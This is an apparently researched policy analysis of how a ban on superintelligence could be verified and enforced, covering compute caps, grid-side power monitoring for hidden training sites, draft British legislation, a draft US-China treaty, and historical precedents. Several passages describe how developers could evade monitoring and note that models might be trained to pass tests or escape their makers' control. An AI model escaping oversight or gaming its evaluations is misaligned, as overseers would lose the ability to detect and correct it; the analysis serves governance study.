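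Electricity meter data can give inspectors a closer look at what a data centre is doing, if the utility cooperates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that distinguishes training a model from running one by how a data centre's power use varies over time. The distinction matters because most proposals would let people keep running existing models.

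Inside a known data centre, inspectors can compare the operator's records with what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model when the operator was cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

Staff may report violations that instruments miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, recommends whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees and national intelligence work. All three have precedents and need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal those people are to it.

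Officials can also test finished models, though in Britain they still need the companies' cooperation.

### How long would a hidden training run take?

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One that sustains 40 per cent of its maximum does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. To reach 10^25 operations, the US bill's threshold, it would need

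10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds

or about 790 years. A thousand such chips would need about 290 days, and ten thousand would need about a month.

The threshold is therefore out of reach for a hobbyist but not for a rich company. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would have cost about $31 million, not counting the building and electricity. With cooling, they would draw about 1.6 megawatts, far too little for a satellite search to detect. Investigators would have most of a year to find the project through its suppliers, power use or staff. A developer who used ten thousand chips to finish sooner would leave investigators only a month, but would need a site large enough to see from space.

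The figures change with the hardware and the threshold. Many developers now use less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and would cut the 290 days to 145. A run of 10^27 operations is a hundred times as large as one of 10^25, so even with the faster arithmetic it would occupy 50,000 chips for 290 days. Hiding that many chips would be very hard. Which case is relevant depends on how much training compute a superintelligence would need, and nobody knows that.

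### Can inspectors find small sites?

Developers can also split a training run across many buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that such runs could exceed every cap yet proposed, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections could together make it possible to monitor them again.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated how much inspection this would take in the United States. A site with only 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 homes, and does so day and night. Most businesses use much less when they are closed. In one measured sample, fewer than 1 per cent of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had such a steady load, so officials could pick those buildings out for a visit.

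A site that shared a meter with a large factory would not stand out, so officials would have to inspect possible hosts at random. Parshall estimates that there are about 235,000 of them. If a run of 10^26 operations used 131 small sites, and inspectors visited 2.3 per cent of the possible hosts over two years, the chance of missing every site would be 0.977^131, or about 5 per cent. This would require about 2,650 visits a year. The US workplace safety agency already makes roughly 30,000.

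Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer sites. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number rises to 40,000 if small sites can be hidden inside much larger hosts. These estimates assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it and that the electricity data have not been falsified. A government can reasonably trust its own utilities' data, but not those of a foreign state that might be hiding a project.

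This kind of search has a precedent. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each of which Parshall estimates drew about as much as 16 AI chips. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the network with what customers' meters recorded there, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. But the method intrudes on privacy. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity, and a civil liberties group sued.

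A high chance of detection may still not deter a developer who expects an enormous reward. On a simple model that Parshall borrows from arms control, a rational developer cheats whenever the chance of detection is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

To deter a developer who would gain nine times as much from success as they would lose from the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than 90 per cent of attempts. A fine would hardly matter to someone who expected superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, which is a practical argument for the prison sentences in the US and British bills.

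### What powers would the British bill create?

ControlAI's draft of the bill starts with the companies that supply or control computing power for AI. The Home Secretary could designate them as regulated providers, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. Each would keep a register of its customers, how much computing power they received and, as far as it knew, what they wanted it for. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that someone was using its chips to break the law. Anyone who falsified or destroyed these records to hide something could go to prison for up to two years.

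Inspectors could enter any premises except private homes, copy records, and operate and test AI systems. They could forbid a company to watch or record the tests, which would make it harder for the company to train a model to pass them. The Home Secretary could also order a company to preserve evidence, or to stop an activity if it seemed likely to break the law and contribute to a superintelligence.

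Two rules would make it easier to prosecute developers for recklessness. If a developer's work had materially improved a dangerous skill such as hacking, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to a superintelligence. Breaking the government's rules on precautions would normally be enough to show that the developer had disregarded that risk. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove that a superintelligence was about to appear.

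The draft is weaker against undeclared sites. Inspectors could visit only those who already had monitoring duties or whom the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect, so they could not make random visits to ordinary factories. Suspicious electricity use might provide those grounds, but the draft does not specifically require utilities to hand over their data. Ministers could probably fill this gap by adding electricity to the resources the bill monitors.

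ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the Home Secretary could achieve much the same as the rejected "kill switch" by ordering particular developers to stop using their equipment. The kill switch would have let ministers shut down whole data centres.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a far more detailed plan for enforcing a ban internationally. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four of its researchers set out a treaty led by the United States and China. They present it as one way to put the October 2025 statement into practice. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

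| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

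The treaty's main cap is a tenth of the US bill's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was well below the US threshold but used about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track their output. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

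Scher and colleagues chose the limits to work together. They estimate that 16 H100 chips running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered group of chips could not quickly complete a prohibited run. Several groups combined could, so the plan also relies on inspections and whistleblowers. They admit that finding every group of this size would be challenging.

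The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the checks. Inspectors would interview researchers, and officials would keep the list of permitted training techniques. The authors propose introducing the treaty in stages and say that countries do not yet have the political will for it.

### Which methods are ready?

Ansari rated the maturity of 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware, from those governments could use today to those that exist only as ideas. The methods most important to a treaty are among the least mature.

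| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Ready | Takes many inspectors and the owner's cooperation |
| Satellite images | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity records | Ready for finding large, steady loads | Other industries also use power around the clock |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Depends on the staff |
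| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term | A determined owner might fake the location |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Needs development | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Needs development | No working prototypes |

Ansari cites an estimate that the meters and off-switches would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips had them. A government that started now might therefore have them in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add security devices to existing chips within one to two years of developing them, provided officials already knew where the chips were.

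Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, three of which rely on people and three on technology. They expect that states could eventually trust the system as a whole, but think cheats could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it is less useful against small hidden sites.

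Governments would not have to wait for verification technology to mature, because people can do much of the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most of the methods it surveys need years of development, but that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. Nuclear inspectors already work on a comparable scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at facilities around the world. Immature technology would therefore mean paying more inspectors, exposing commercial secrets and leaving chips idle, but it would not make a ban impossible.

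Delay could also make a ban harder to enforce, because most of these plans depend on chip-making being concentrated in a few companies. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the time needed to develop the missing tools.

### Would better algorithms make the limits useless?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than four years, a project that now needs 1,000 chips for 290 days would need 16 chips for the same period. The draft treaty would not require anyone to register a group of chips that small.

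The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow this down. Parshall's calculations assume that algorithms would still improve by 50 per cent a year under those limits. At that rate, the same change would take about ten years. Officials could lower the caps, but they would then have to monitor more people with harmless projects, and eventually owners of ordinary computers.

Steady reductions in the compute needed to train AI shorten the time a ban can last, but they don't defeat it. A sudden advance would be more dangerous to a ban. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. If somebody discovered how to build a superintelligence with a few ordinary computers, no chip controls could prevent it.

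Recent progress has also weakened one of the treaty's assumptions. The treaty was written in 2025 on the assumption that existing models were probably not capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. It came with a warning that if such a model existed, officials would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new ones. METR's tentative finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that such a model may already exist. Monitoring what models do is much more intrusive than checking for large training runs, and it may miss more.

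### Published models and missed abilities

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of these models' weights were already public. Their plan would let people run these models but limit further training to 10^23 operations. This limit is one of the weaker parts of the plan because, by their own figures, an unregistered group of 16 chips could reach it in about ten weeks.

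Published model weights would largely defeat the US bill's precursor rules if courts read those rules literally, because officials could not find every copy on private computers. But published weights would not defeat a ban on building much more capable systems, as long as no published model was close to superintelligence. Enforcers would have to act before a developer published one that was.

A model that fails a hacking test may still be able to hack into a computer, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as being at an early stage. Under a law that relied entirely on tests, a superintelligent model could therefore go undetected.

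Compute caps avoid this problem because officials can count operations without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate abilities directly, but note that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Caps are crude and can miss some abilities, which is a good reason to set them low and combine them with tests. These measures make a ban more expensive but still workable.

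### Can a government restrict research?

Chip controls don't stop scientists from looking for better algorithms, which gradually make the controls less effective. Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting ban has to cover some research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they note that the US already restricts the publication of nuclear research.

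The nuclear comparison also shows how hard it is to contain an idea. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The leak did not let just anyone build a bomb, because bomb-makers still needed uranium or plutonium, but using a better AI training algorithm might require only computers that many people already own.

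The burden would also fall on people other than the few who want to build a superintelligence. A method for training a medical model with half the data may work equally well for a general one, so officials would have to decide who may publish it. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance, so a broad ban on AI papers would face a serious constitutional challenge. Baker and colleagues add that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power unless governments limit what inspectors may collect and do.

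Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a handful of people might control it. That risk is a reason to accept some restrictions, but it does not show that officials would keep them narrow.

The British bill would intrude less on ordinary science than the treaty, because its ban on automated research would leave most human researchers free to improve algorithms. It could still restrict academics who deliberately make AI better at hacking, even for defensive purposes. Compute limits in Britain would also lose their effect faster than under the treaty, because most human work on algorithms could continue.

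Someone who rejects limits on research can still support a ban enforced through chips, but should expect it to buy years rather than decades.

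## Would a ban work if other countries did not join?

A ban that only the United States adopted would probably delay superintelligence but not prevent it, because developers elsewhere could continue. Opponents think such a ban would be worse than useless. Daniel Castro of ITIF argues that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", and that the Sanders and Casar bill would give China a decisive lead in the most important technology of the coming decades while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Dario Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead when he called for a slower pace in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

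The argument about competition with China counts against a ban on superintelligence only if China is trying to build superintelligence, could catch up, and would refuse to stop. A lead must also be worth having even if nobody can control the superintelligence that gets built.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

President Trump thinks there is a race. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was ahead of China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. But he calls all AI "superintelligence", so he may not have meant the systems that the bill would ban.

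The Chinese government's published plans focus more on using AI than on surpassing human intelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should adopt AI, but none for building superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

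There is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that the state has made it a priority. The government could have secret plans, but the difference between company and state still matters because Chinese leaders can stop a company when they want to. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was to begin.

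### Could China catch up?

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best publicly available American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The real gap may be larger, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased models.

A US lead of months would not last long if American companies stopped improving their models. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and would advance half as fast as American ones do now. They would reach today's American level in 16 months and then move ahead. Castro is therefore probably right that the US would lose its lead in a long halt. But building a superintelligence might take much longer than matching today's models, and nobody knows how much longer.

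Limited access to advanced chips would slow China down. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the most advanced AI chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. He said these companies had ordered few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they can rent in overseas data centres. But Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success, and better methods can partly make up for fewer chips, as DeepSeek-V3 showed.

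China's AI progress may also depend partly on America's. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If he is right, an American ban would slow China too, because Chinese groups would have less advanced AI to steal.

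A ban could reduce the risk, although Castro is literally right that it would do "nothing to eliminate" it. If American companies would otherwise get to superintelligence first, stopping them would give researchers everywhere more time to learn how to control it. But some of the companies' researchers and money would probably move abroad, and the first developer to succeed might be more careless than the American companies would have been.

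### Would China agree to stop?

Castro's prediction is about what China would do if the US stopped on its own, not whether China would accept a ban covering both countries. The US government has not publicly offered such a ban.

In public, Chinese leaders have sounded more willing than American ones to accept common rules. During his state visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate than to compete on AI and should keep it under human control (Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his appeal and Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). At the United Nations, Trump had called such rules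 a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the US and China agreed at their September summit to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name is therefore not evidence that the talks are about superintelligence in particular.

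The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

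According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump also said he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish wire story). None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still help a later ban, because governments that tell each other about accidents will have better evidence of a common danger.

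China also has reasons not to sign a ban. Xi can sincerely want humans to control AI and still let Chinese companies build a superintelligence that he expects to control. A ban would hold back the leading American companies, but it would also preserve China's disadvantage in chips and require China to admit foreign inspectors. Chinese leaders might see it as a trick to keep them behind, especially while the US is tightening its chip controls. Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. The chip controls give governments more time to agree on a ban but probably make a treaty harder to negotiate.

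Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes it hard for them to act aggressively together. That seems a fair summary. China would almost certainly not stop alone, but nobody has tested whether it would stop together with the US. The American president currently opposes an agreement more openly than China does.

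### Is a lead worth having?

The answer depends on what a superintelligence would do for the country that built it. Suppose the US and China each choose to build one or hold back. The table ranks the four outcomes for the US, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), under three beliefs about what a superintelligence would do. China's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Superintelligence is a prize | It is a shared danger | It is dangerous, but coming second is worse |
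|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the US builds | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Only China builds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both build | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If superintelligence is a prize, the US does better by building it whatever China does. The US gets 3 instead of 2 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China builds. China reasons the same way, so both build, although both would prefer that neither did. Trump's remark about winning and Castro's argument both fit this column.

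If superintelligence is a shared danger, the US does better by holding back whatever China does, because each extra project is another chance to lose control and the country that builds it first gains nothing. Des Browne, writing for RUSI, sees the danger as shared, arguing that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would "strip all states of their sovereignty".

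The last column is closest to what several AI company leaders believe. In that scenario, the US should hold back if China does and build if China builds. Both countries would like to stop, but neither will unless it trusts the other to do the same, so a treaty with good inspections could get both to stop.

Some rough arithmetic shows where the line between these beliefs falls. Suppose that China is going to build a superintelligence anyway, and that each project has an independent chance *p* of ending in a global catastrophe. Let *C* be the harm of a catastrophe, and *D* the harm to the US of coming second to a China that controls its system. If the US joins the race, assume that it has an even chance of winning and suffers no harm if it wins. Joining raises the chance of catastrophe from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)², but lowers the chance of coming second from 1 − *p* to half of (1 − *p*)². It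 is the better choice only if

*p* × *C* < *D* × (1 + *p*) ÷ 2

If coming second would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the US should join the race only if *p* is below about 5 per cent. If it would be half as bad, the US should join if *p* is anything up to 33 per cent. Two people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore disagree about a ban because one fears Chinese domination much more. This calculation leaves out the benefits of superintelligence and the possibility that an American project would be safer than a Chinese one, both of which would favour building.

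Castro's argument is also about advanced AI in general, and a lead in systems that people can control is clearly worth having. An American company would be at a disadvantage if it could not train a better model for cyber defence while a Chinese company could. This is a strong objection to the bill's pause at 10^25 operations and to its precursor rules, but a much weaker one to a ban limited to systems that nobody can control.

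### Should a law or a treaty come first?

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He replied that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

Casar is right about other industries, but this does not answer the objection. American drug companies have to test their products even if foreign ones do not, and the US can keep an untested foreign drug off its market. It could not keep out the effects of a superintelligence that had escaped from a foreign laboratory.

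The bill's instruction to pursue international agreements is a better answer. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits, including a ban, with Xi. But Congress can only tell officials to seek a treaty. It cannot make a president who opposes global rules negotiate well, and the Senate would have to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority.

Under the bill, the American pause would start before any such negotiation. This could persuade other governments that the US was serious, but it would also give up some American bargaining power, because negotiators could no longer offer to stop in exchange for China stopping. Legislators could avoid this by writing a law that took full effect only when China adopted an equivalent one and accepted inspections. A conditional law would also meet the industry's objection, but it would let China decide when the American ban began.

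Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants to start with a more modest step than a ban. "We urgently need an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards," he said in September. A ban would also need inspections, so its supporters lose little by backing him.

Browne proposes that Britain ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it worldwide. The British government wants to start with international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent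 checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill.

The compact would not ban superintelligence. Its advantage is that the US and China are both in the G20 and have both already endorsed human control in some form. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so Trump could insist on wording that changes nothing. He and Xi are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the British presidency begins.

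Even without China, a coalition of the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could slow any country that refused to join, because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines to produce them. But the coalition would have to keep this up until China joined or had built its own supply chain.

### What do earlier bans suggest?

Supporters often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. In *Superintelligent AI*, a speech to the House of Lords, Clement-Jones (2026) used it to argue that governments can agree quickly when a threat is universal, even during the Cold War. He wrongly said that every country signed within two years. About two dozen signed at first, and it took until 2009 for every country to ratify.

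The Montreal Protocol's slow growth in membership is a useful precedent for judging a ban on superintelligence. China did not join until 1991 and India until 1992, after richer members had agreed to help poorer ones pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. Similar funding and trade restrictions might bring reluctant countries into an AI treaty, and chips are at least as easy to withhold as refrigerants.

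A ban on superintelligence would lack two other conditions that helped the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemical companies could develop substitutes that cooled food about as well, but narrow AI tools probably could not do everything a superintelligence could. Scientists had also measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, while the evidence that a superintelligence would escape control is still indirect.

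Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the reason, along with American protection for allies who might otherwise have built their own. It also helped that making bomb material takes large plants that inspectors can find, which is roughly true of the data centres that train today's largest models too.

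India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has lived with these exceptions partly because nuclear states can deter one another. Nobody could deter a superintelligence that had escaped its makers, so a ban that stopped all but one country might fail completely. A superintelligence treaty would be fairer in one respect, because nobody has a superintelligence yet, whereas the nuclear treaty let five countries keep weapons they already had.

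Human cloning shows that a prohibition can hold without a binding global treaty. Britain has banned reproductive cloning, but the US has never passed a federal ban, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly passed only a non-binding declaration, which 34 countries voted against. Still, there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. China showed that it will punish its own scientists in this field when a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 for editing the genes of human embryos that became babies. But cloning a person offers no military advantage and little profit, and most scientists oppose it. Companies expect superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, so a norm alone would probably not stop them.

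Biological weapons are the best example opponents of a ban can cite. The US renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty, and in 1972 it signed a convention that banned them worldwide. The Soviet Union signed too, but the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviets secretly expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

Yet the US did not regret giving up its own biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and American officials doubted that germs were much use in war, since they are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that releases them. Browne would say much the same about a superintelligence that nobody can control. For someone who expects the winner of the race to control it, the Soviet programme is a reason not to stop first, and not to sign any agreement that lacks inspections.
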